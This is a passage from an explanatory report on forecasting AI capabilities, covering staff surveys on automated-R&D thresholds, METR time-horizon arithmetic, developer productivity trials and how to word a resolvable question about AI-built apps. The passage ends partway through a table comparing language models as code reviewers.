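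A bigger problem was the form of the question. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who saw a 0.1% chance. Yet Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low. The sample was also small. Even if all 15 answers are right, they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 18% of similar staff believing that the model had met the threshold.

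METR also objected to the framing. Employees knew that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with those who had given high answers, which could lower the count of yes answers but not raise it. If some respondents had pictured too easy a threshold, others had probably pictured one that was too hard, and might have changed their no to a yes after an explanation.

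METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of the model automating a field of research, even though it had been public for months. Anthropic had some similar evidence, since the model had failed at many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

For the next model, Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would again have lowered the numbers, but didn't hold one. The 5 out of 18 for Mythos Preview is therefore comparable with the 5 out of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up, but not with the zero after it. A reader comparing the published conclusions could see a jump from zero to 28%, even though the initial answers barely changed.

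Survey results also depend on who is asked. The average estimated productivity gain fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, a stronger model, because Anthropic had stopped recruiting mainly heavy users. The median stayed at 100%, and individual estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Heavy users know the model best, but they may use it heavily because their work is unusually easy to automate.

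By autumn 2026, the dispute had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it sped up research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Six weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and staff surveys and had interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports the main result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

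The two findings may be compatible. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. On this central estimate, the increase would clearly exceed a safety threshold of 1.5 times but fall just short of one set at 2 times.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so verdicts from before and after then may not measure the same thing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seems to have been crossed already. People who have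 read the same evidence will keep disagreeing like this when a threshold depends on the word "dramatic".

### Expert forecasts and two versions of full automation

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the rest of a question's wording can affect the answers, even when its quality threshold stays the same. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), part of that series, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They were surveyed in autumn 2023, so their forecasts are now dated.

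Some of the researchers estimated when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the forecasts were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by more than five times as much.

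The order of the questions may explain some of this. Researchers who got the occupation version gave dates for particular jobs and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult example in mind when they reached the general question. Those who got the task version may have pictured the kind of short, well-defined task that AI is usually tested on. Each researcher answered only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the conflicting answers.

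The response format also affected the answers. Some respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach a stated level, such as 50%, while others gave the chance for a stated year. The second format tends to produce later dates.

The survey also had 39 narrower milestones, several of them about programming. One was to write "concise, efficient, human-readable" code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, which sorts a list. The project is clear, but all three adjectives are vague. Another was to build a payment processing site from scratch, which the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance by 2028. In that short form, the milestone could mean a site that handles one test payment or one that a bank would approve.

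The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a more recent source run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys the same group of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work at AI companies. Its forecast that AI will assist with 18% of work hours by 2030 uses a very low threshold, since AI can assist with an hour of work without finishing anything.

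To deal with vagueness in its question about the overall pace of progress, LEAP asked experts to predict how the panel would judge the outcome. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and the experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world that year. In the rapid scenario, AI "outcompetes any human software engineer" and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In results published in November 2025, the experts predicted on average that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

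The panel thus resolves its own question. This gives the question a definite answer without anyone having to define "outcompetes", and averaging over hundreds of people reduces the influence of one strict judge. But the 23% is a forecast of a vote, not the probability that the rapid scenario will come true, and the voters' standards may rise as AI improves. For example, an expert who would have called today's agents astonishing in 2023 may find them ordinary by 2030.

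A loose threshold can also be easier to judge. In another LEAP question, the experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 clearly meets that standard. If the question had required AI to find a proof alone, the resolver would have had to decide how much Alpöge's guidance mattered.

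### Feeling faster while working slower

Clear wording can't help if respondents are wrong about their own work. METR tested this in a randomized trial in early 2025 (Becker et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers decided what counted as finished, as they normally would.

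Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

The trial measured how long experts needed on code they already knew well, with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI was bad at programming or how much it could do alone. It does show that people who had just done the work could be wrong about whether AI had helped at all. Respondents asked for a general impression of AI, with no particular task in mind, have even less evidence to base an answer on.

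METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones (METR, 2026). The intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by then than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more.

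More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A small number of missing tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose developers hold back tasks that make up 15% of their work, and AI would cut the time for those tasks by 60% and for the rest by 4%. The true saving would be 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 12%, three times the measured 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) expresses more confidence, describing newer models as causing "material acceleration".

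The quality threshold also became less stable. Some developers told METR that their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in code quality or in the number of tests and amount of documentation. If developers stop at a lower standard when AI is allowed, part of the measured time saving is work they left undone. If they use the spare time to write more tests, the measurement understates how much time AI saves. To separate speed from quality, METR would have to check the work done with and without AI against the same standard.

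One problem with self-reports is that "faster" has several meanings. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. For value, it asked three questions, including how long it would have taken to deliver "equally valuable work" without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to these three questions were between 1.4 and 2 times.

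Both kinds of answer can be right. Suppose someone with a 40-hour week spends 30 hours on important work that would have taken 60 hours without AI, and 10 hours on charts and dashboards that would also have taken 60. The week's tasks would have taken 120 hours, so the person is 3 times as fast. But without AI, they would never have spent 60 hours on charts and dashboards. If each of those 60 hours is worth a sixth as much as an hour of important work, the week's output is worth 60 + 10 = 70 hours of important work, or 1.75 times a normal week's output.

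METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### How to ask instead

Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a certain kind of work should describe a piece of that work, state the quality threshold, and ask about what the respondent has recently seen. The table shows four common questions rewritten this way.

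| Common question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Do you trust AI-generated code? | Think of the last change an AI wrote for you. Did you use it, and did you read it first? |
| How much of your work can you fully delegate to AI? | Of the last five tasks you gave an AI, how many results did you use without changing anything? |
| Could AI replace a junior programmer? | Here is a shopkeeper's one-page description of an invoicing program. What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the AI's first version would issue 1,000 correct invoices with no repairs? |
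| How much faster does AI make you? | Without AI, how long would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's? |

Asking about the *last* task matters because people otherwise tend to pick a memorable one. The answers can then be combined into a success rate, which with 400 respondents has a margin of error of about 5 points from chance alone. The rate still covers only the tasks that people choose to give an AI, which are probably the ones they expect it to do well. The survey should therefore also record each task's size and whether the respondent had considered doing it without AI.

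A question about the future can't rely on a recent episode, so it needs the example project and the threshold even more. It should also let people give any probability. If the lowest answer covers everything under 50%, a reader can't tell a remote risk from a substantial one, so METR suggested that Anthropic's survey either accept any probability or add an option for under 1%.

The follow-up should go to everyone, or to a random sample if that costs too much, and not only to people whose answers look surprising. A neutral version would be "What did you imagine the AI delivering, and what would have made you answer differently?" The interviewer can then explain the threshold and repeat the question. Publishing the answers from before and after the explanation would show readers how much of the result came from misunderstanding. Anthropic noticed the conflicting answers because it had also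 asked about week-long tasks and respondents' own productivity gains. Even a survey without interviews should therefore include at least one concrete question that can expose a conflict.

With enough respondents, the survey can measure the threshold's effect directly by asking a random half whether the AI's program would be usable and the other half whether it would be as good as a professional's. With 200 people in each half, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. METR also recommends asking managers or researchers who study productivity, since they may judge the value of AI's work better than the people using it. But a manager who never opens the code will miss faults that a maintainer would notice, so the person who has to fix the program when it breaks is usually the best respondent for questions about quality.

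## Working out how far the threshold moves a forecast

Survey answers and benchmark scores show that a stricter threshold lowers the estimate, but a forecaster usually wants to know how many months it adds to the forecast. Task horizons can give a rough answer because they have grown at a fairly steady rate.

### From two horizons to a delay

Suppose an AI has a horizon of 50 minutes under a loose threshold and 8 minutes under a strict one. The strict horizon has to double about 2.6 times to reach 50 minutes. If it doubles every 3.6 months, that takes about nine and a half months. In general:

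months of delay = doubling time × log2(loose horizon / strict horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. The project's length doesn't appear in the formula because two horizons that double at the same rate stay the same number of months apart.

The table uses Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizons of 50 minutes based on tests and 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. For reliability, it uses 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling times are 3.6 months, the recent figure, and 7 months, which METR found for 2019 to 2025.

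| Stricter threshold | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers instead of tests | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18.5 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |

METR used the same reasoning when it published its first horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), noting that even a tenfold error in the measurements would change a capability's arrival time by only about two years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the 7-month rate.

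If the two effects multiply, requiring both mergeable code and 80% success adds a total of 6 doublings, which makes the forecast date 22 to 42 months later.

### How firm the doublings are

The reliability gap depends on METR's fitted curve. AIs occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute, although METR's S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on them. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

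In March, METR (2026) tested this by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the imaginary results were better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. METR also thinks errors in the human times widen the gap between the two horizons. One method suggests that removing the errors would cut the 50% horizon by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by about 20%, but METR is very unsure of both figures.

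| Version of the reliability gap | 50% and 80% horizons | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 12 hours and 70 minutes | 3.4 | 12 to 24 months |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 8.4 hours and 84 minutes | 2.6 | 9 to 18 months |
| No failures on short tasks | 9 hours and about 2 hours | 2.2 | 8 to 15 months |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the paper behind METR's announcement, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, a gap of 2.3 doublings. A forecaster who wants a single number could reasonably use 2.5 doublings, which means a delay of 9 to 18 months.

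The quality gap may also be smaller than it looks. Of its 2.6 doublings, 1.9 lie between 8 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's longer tasks are barely harder for AIs than shorter ones. If AIs crossed that range instantly, the remaining 0.7 doublings would take three to five months. That assumption is extreme, and SWE-bench's issues may not follow the same pattern.

A forecaster can also use past models to check the shift without a doubling time, by finding when the loose horizon was as long as the strict one is today. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 8-minute horizon when maintainers judged the work. When the work was judged by tests, the horizon was 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 31 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The test-based horizon therefore passed 8 minutes between 7 and 15 months before Sonnet 4.5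 came out.

The same check works for reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR's January revision (2026) puts the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The 80% horizon therefore lags the 50% horizon by 10 to 12 months. Both lags fit the formula better with the faster doubling time.

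### If the stricter horizon grows more slowly

The formula assumes that both horizons double at the same rate. METR expects this to hold across different success rates. But a commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that the 80% horizons of recent models were growing more slowly than before. Another commenter suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, in which case the 80% horizons hadn't fallen behind. Naam argues that horizons on real work keep falling further behind those on benchmarks.

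If the two rates differ, the delay has a second part:

months of delay = strict doubling time × log2(loose horizon / strict horizon) + (strict doubling time − loose doubling time) × log2(target length / loose horizon)

The second part grows with the project's length. The table starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizons of 50 and 8 minutes and shows how many months each would take to reach a working day or a working week.

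| Judge and doubling time | Months to 8 hours | Months to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, 3.6 months | 12 | 20 |
| Maintainers, 3.6 months | 21 | 30 |
| Maintainers, 5 months | 30 | 41 |
| Maintainers, 7 months | 41 | 58 |

If both horizons double at the same rate, maintainers' approval comes nine and a half months after success on the tests, however long the target task is. If the maintainers' horizon instead takes 7 months to double, the delay is about 30 months for a day's work and 37 months for a week's work. The difference in rates can therefore matter much more than the initial gap, and METR's data on maintainers are far too noisy to show which row is right.

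A strict horizon could also grow faster than a loose one. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If that is right, AI is approaching human reliability faster than the usual chart suggests. But the AI will look too good by comparison if the human success rates are too low, and METR (2026) explains that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

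### Combining several requirements

A phrase like "production ready" usually covers several requirements. Suppose that the shopkeeper's program must issue correct invoices, restore a backup, pass a security review, run for three months and work without human repairs, and that an AI would meet each requirement 90% of the time.

- If the requirements are independent, the AI meets all five 59% of the time (0.9^5).
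- If they always fail together, it meets all five 90% of the time.
- If no program ever fails more than one of them, each requirement spoils a different 10% of the programs, and only 50% pass.

The five separate rates can't narrow the answer any further than 50% to 90%.

Failures probably cluster. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task and found that in 83% of the sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, that would have happened in about 60% of the sets. These were repeated attempts at one task, not different requirements for one program, but the result is a reason to be wary of simply multiplying probabilities.

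A better method is to estimate the probability that the AI meets each requirement, assuming it has met the earlier ones. For example, the forecaster might give 90% to correct invoices, 95% to a working backup if the invoices are correct, and then 97%, 98% and 98% to the remaining requirements. The product is about 80%. This also shows which requirements barely lower the forecast, because their conditional probabilities are close to 100%.

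Extra requirements can also delay a "yes". To have an even chance of meeting five independent requirements, the AI needs an 87% chance of meeting each one. On the curve through 12 hours and 70 minutes, the 87% horizon is 4.6 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. A question with five such requirements would therefore resolve "yes" about 17 months later than a question with one, even at the faster doubling time. If the requirements always failed together, there would be no delay.

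### Scores that stay near zero and then jump

An all-or-nothing threshold can hide steady gains for a long time. Suppose a project has 20 independent steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between the first and third rows, the AI's success rate on each step rises by ten percentage points, but someone who sees only finished projects would notice little change. A further rise of nine points per step increases the success rate on whole projects by 70 points.

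Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines these as capabilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly above a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. One common metric, exact match, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they scored the same kind of task with a metric that gave partial credit, performance improved smoothly.

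*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the argument in a general form. Let *z* be a hidden score that rises gradually with model size, and let τ be the pass mark. If the benchmark reports only whether *z* is greater than τ, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, even though *z* has no jump there.

Later work suggests that the metric doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two sets of multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks that still jump after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and translation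 into the phonetic alphabet. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time during training, which is hard to explain by a pass mark.

A forecaster can use both the success rate and the partial score without settling this debate. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the choice of metric also raises the question of what it means to master a task. The shopkeeper can't use a program that gets 19 steps right and corrupts the accounts at the twentieth, so the jump from 12% to 82% matters to them even if the AI improved smoothly. But the partial score gives an earlier warning that success may be close. If an AI already gets 90% of the steps right, a run of failed projects is weak evidence that success is far away.

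The warning can also be false, because a partial score can stay at 90% for years if the last few faults are the hardest to remove.

### Which way each error points

Some mistakes in setting or reading a threshold make AI look better than it is, and others make it look worse. The table gives their sizes in doublings where there is enough evidence for a rough calculation.

| Error | Effect on the estimate of AI | Rough size |
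|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | Too high | Up to 2.6 doublings for tests compared with maintainers |
| Chosen showcase | Too high | 3.9 doublings if the AI succeeds one time in ten |
| Unstated human help | Too high | Not measured |
| Zero-defect standard | Too low | No limit |
| Single attempt without feedback | Too low | Not measured |
| Missing human baseline | Too low | About 1.2 doublings for maintainers |
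| Standard raised after each success | Too low | Depends on how fast it rises |

The estimate for showcases uses METR's curve with GPT-5's slope. On that curve, a project at which the AI succeeds 10% of the time is about 15 times as long as one at which it succeeds half the time. A reader who assumes the announced project is typical would therefore expect that level of ability 14 months too early if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 27 months too early if it is 7 months.

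Lenient grading is hard to avoid, even for careful benchmark designers. METR points out that AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, and that they do a lot of this training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark designer therefore has to make gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own.

If Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, measuring it against the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human work raises its 50% horizon from 8 minutes to about 18. This shrinks the gap between the test-based and maintainer-based horizons from 2.6 doublings to 1.5, and the delay from 9.5–18.5 months to 5–10 months. Letting the AI respond to one round of comments would probably shorten the delay further.

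Requiring a very high success rate creates the same problem. In a discussion of *improved visualizations of metr time horizons paper*, a commenter expected a 95% standard to underestimate AI progress, and suggested first measuring how often human experts succeed when told to focus on reliability. Without that number, readers tend to assume that people would score 100%.

Judges who raise their standard after each success can slow apparent progress a lot. Suppose AI horizons double every 3.6 months, but the length of project that judges find impressive doubles every year. AI then gains on the standard by 2.3 doublings a year instead of 3.3, so a milestone six doublings away takes 31 months instead of 22.

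A forecaster shouldn't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel. A company's announcement may combine a lenient grader, a hand-picked project and undisclosed help, and a sceptic's test may combine a single attempt with a zero-defect standard. It is better to correct for each error separately and say which corrections are guesses.

### Turning the delay into a probability

Most forecasting questions have a deadline, so the forecaster has to turn a delay in months into a change in probability. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks AI is most likely to meet the loose threshold at the end of 2028, and their uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 months. The stricter threshold moves the whole curve later by 10 or 18 months.

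| Deadline | Loose threshold | 10 months later | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| End of 2029 | 75% | 54% | 37% |
| End of 2032 | Over 99% | 98% | 95% |

The threshold matters most when the deadline is close to the expected date. It can turn a likely "yes" into a likely "no" for a 2029 deadline, but it hardly matters for a 2032 deadline, where the forecaster's time is better spent considering whether progress will continue.

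The gap is measured in doublings, so faster progress shortens the delay. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months, maintainers' approval would come less than five months after success on the tests. Slower progress would lengthen the delay. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that doubling times would return to about 7 months in 2026 or 2027. The recent 3.6-month estimate shows no sign of this slowdown, but a forecast for 2030 should allow for it.

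The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares two meanings of "80% success". An AI might succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The second standard is stricter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post puts the horizon at 21.1 minutes under the looser standard and 0.8 minutes under the stricter one. The gap is 4.7 doublings, or 20 months at the post's doubling time of 4.3 months.

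The post's forecasts match this calculation. Under steady exponential growth, AI reaches an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 under the looser meaning and 20 months later, in October 2030, under the stricter one. If growth accelerates, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029, which are 11 months apart.

The size of the gap is in doubt. METR researchers replied that their method already comes close to the stricter meaning. One statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The post had counted noise in the estimated human times as real variation in difficulty, which could explain much of the disagreement.

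### When the answer changes, and not only the date

Some thresholds, such as a requirement of no bugs at all, rule out a "yes" rather than delay it. A required success rate can have the same effect if performance has a ceiling. One of the curves that METR tried never rises above 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. At that rate, a human professional wouldn't reach 99.9%. If AI has a similar ceiling, a question that requires 99.9% will never resolve "yes", however long the AI's 50% horizon becomes.

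Progress could also level off between the two thresholds. One of the growth curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* flattens out, and it fits METR's past data about as well as the others. On that curve, AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon even at 50% success. A forecaster who gives such a plateau a 10% chance should leave that 10% out when calculating how many months the higher threshold adds, because on a plateau AI would never reach it.

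The threshold can also determine whether anyone uses the AI. METR says some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, because failures are costly and hard to notice. A company may therefore refuse to use an AI for such a task even if it succeeds 90% of the time.

A forecaster can tell these cases from an ordinary delay by imagining that the question stays open for another ten years. If the probability of a "yes" under the strict threshold rises close to the probability under the loose one, the formula applies. If it stays far below, the two wordings are different questions and need separate forecasts.

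## A worked question from draft to resolution

The draft question is "Will AI be able to build a production-ready app with no bugs by the end of 2028?" Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could say for certain how it resolves. This draft fails because "production-ready" and "no bugs" would still be unclear to someone who had seen every app AI built by the end of 2028.

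### Replacing the vague words

The first change is to remove "no bugs" from the draft, since nearly all professional software would fail that test. Comparing AI's apps with professionals' apps instead gives the question "Will AI build apps that reviewers accept about as often as professionals' apps?" The new wording also drops "be able to", which would make the resolver guess about apps that nobody had asked an AI to build.

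To tell reviewers what should stop them from accepting an app, the final version borrows the idea of blocking faults from Lu and colleagues and names four. An app fails if it can't do something the client asked for, loses data, shows a wrong amount or date, or lets someone see data they shouldn't, but not if its only fault is a misaligned button.

A review isn't enough to show that an app is "production-ready". *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak sign of the code's quality afterwards. So each accepted app also has to survive 30 days of use, while office workers run 500 of the client's real records through it. By the rule of three, 500 records without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.6%.

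The last requirement is that another programmer can change the app. Having someone attempt a real change is a safer test than an automatic measure of code complexity, which may miss what matters. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares second changes built on human code with second changes built on an AI agent's code. When only one of the two succeeded, standard maintainability measures looked nearly the same whether it was the change built on human code or the one built on the agent's.

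### Choosing the projects and the help allowed

If an AI company chooses the app, it will choose one that its AI can build, so the projects should come from real commissions, as most projects in the Remote Labor Index do. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private so that AI companies can't train on them. But their index can't settle this question, because it excludes back-end work and anything that takes time to evaluate.

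Buying past commissions is much cheaper than ordering new ones, and the professional's version already exists. But freelancers who choose which work to sell will probably offer their best, which would make the human baseline too high. In the final version, each freelancer lists every eligible app from the year, and the organiser picks one at random.

The organiser also publishes a digital fingerprint of the project files before the AI starts. This short code is computed from the files and changes if anyone alters them, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody swapped a hard project for an easy one.

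The AI gets $1,000 per project. The index's projects cost $633 and took 28.9 hours on average, or about $22 an hour, so an app that takes a professional 40 to 200 hours would cost roughly $900 to $4,400. For most of that range, $1,000 is less than a freelancer would charge. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million per task, which would not test whether the AI can compete with a freelancer on cost.

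### How many projects

One success proves very little, and even 20 projects leave a lot of doubt. The usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of projects. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula works badly for small samples and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The exact interval is a little wider and more cautious.

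| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 54 of 60 | 82% to 98% | 80% to 95% | 79% to 96% |

The usual formula gives an impossible 103% in one case and complete certainty in another. Under the exact interval, 18 successes out of 20 could come from an AI that fails almost a third of the time or from one that almost never fails.

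Requiring a perfect score doesn't help. An AI that is 95% reliable would fail a rule of 20 out of 20, like the 20-proof test in Marcus and Brundage's bet, about 64% of the time. Under a rule of 18 out of 20, it would pass 92% of the time, but an AI that is only 80% reliable would also pass 21% of the time.

The final version compares two success rates, so noise in either one affects the result. Suppose professionals' apps pass the whole procedure 70% of the time, and the question resolves "yes" if the AI's success rate is no more than 10 percentage points lower.

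| Projects | Margin | Chance of "yes" if the AI also passes 70% | Chance of "yes" if the AI passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 81% | 31% |
| 60 | 6 | 90% | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% | 8% |

Sixty projects seem a reasonable compromise. The figures treat the two versions of a project as independent, but a hard project probably makes both versions worse, which would make the real test slightly more accurate. Projects from the same client would make it less accurate, so the final version allows only one per client.

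### How far judges agree

Two judges can agree often just because both accept most of what they see. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two judges review the same 100 apps:

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 60 | 10 |
| Judge A rejects | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 apps, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.80. Each accepts 70%, so if they had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the apps. This is the chance agreement, *p*ₑ. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

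κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed procedure for testing AI in companies, uses a score in a decision only if kappa is at least 0.6. If kappa is lower, the evaluators have to rewrite their instructions. The judges in the example would need to agree on about 83 apps to reach 0.6.

How much judges agree depends on what they have to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters agreed 99.8% of the time on objective checks, such as whether a computed value was right. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no consensus on the readability of code. Nine computer science students had rated 124 pieces of Java code, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, was only 0.23. This difference is the main reason the final version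 relies on faults that a reviewer can reproduce.

The number of judges and the voting rule also affect how much good work passes. In METR's blinded review, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers accepted good human work 68% of the time. If two such reviewers judge independently and both have to accept, only 46% of good human work passes (0.68²). A rule requiring AI work to pass half the time would then fail an AI as good as the professionals. In the table, each reviewer also wrongly accepts 10% of bad work, which is an invented figure.

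| Rule | Good work that passes | Bad work that passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 68% | 10% |
| Both of two | 46% | 1% |
| Either of two | 90% | 19% |
| At least two of three | 76% | 3% |

A two-out-of-three rule does better than a single reviewer on both counts. If the reviewers always agreed, every rule would give the same result as one reviewer. Real panels fall somewhere between full agreement and independent judgment. The comparative threshold corrects for any remaining strictness, since the same panel also judges the professionals' apps.

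The final version requires the organiser to publish kappa but sets no minimum. In a trial with 30 apps, a kappa of 0.52 would have a margin of error of about 0.34 either way, so passing a cut-off of 0.6 would depend mostly on chance.

### Language models as judges

Replacing the reviewers with language models would save a lot of money, and the models have improved quickly at judging short programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that older models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when they also had to explain and fix the fault. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

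| | Wrongly rejected, verdict only | Wrongly rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
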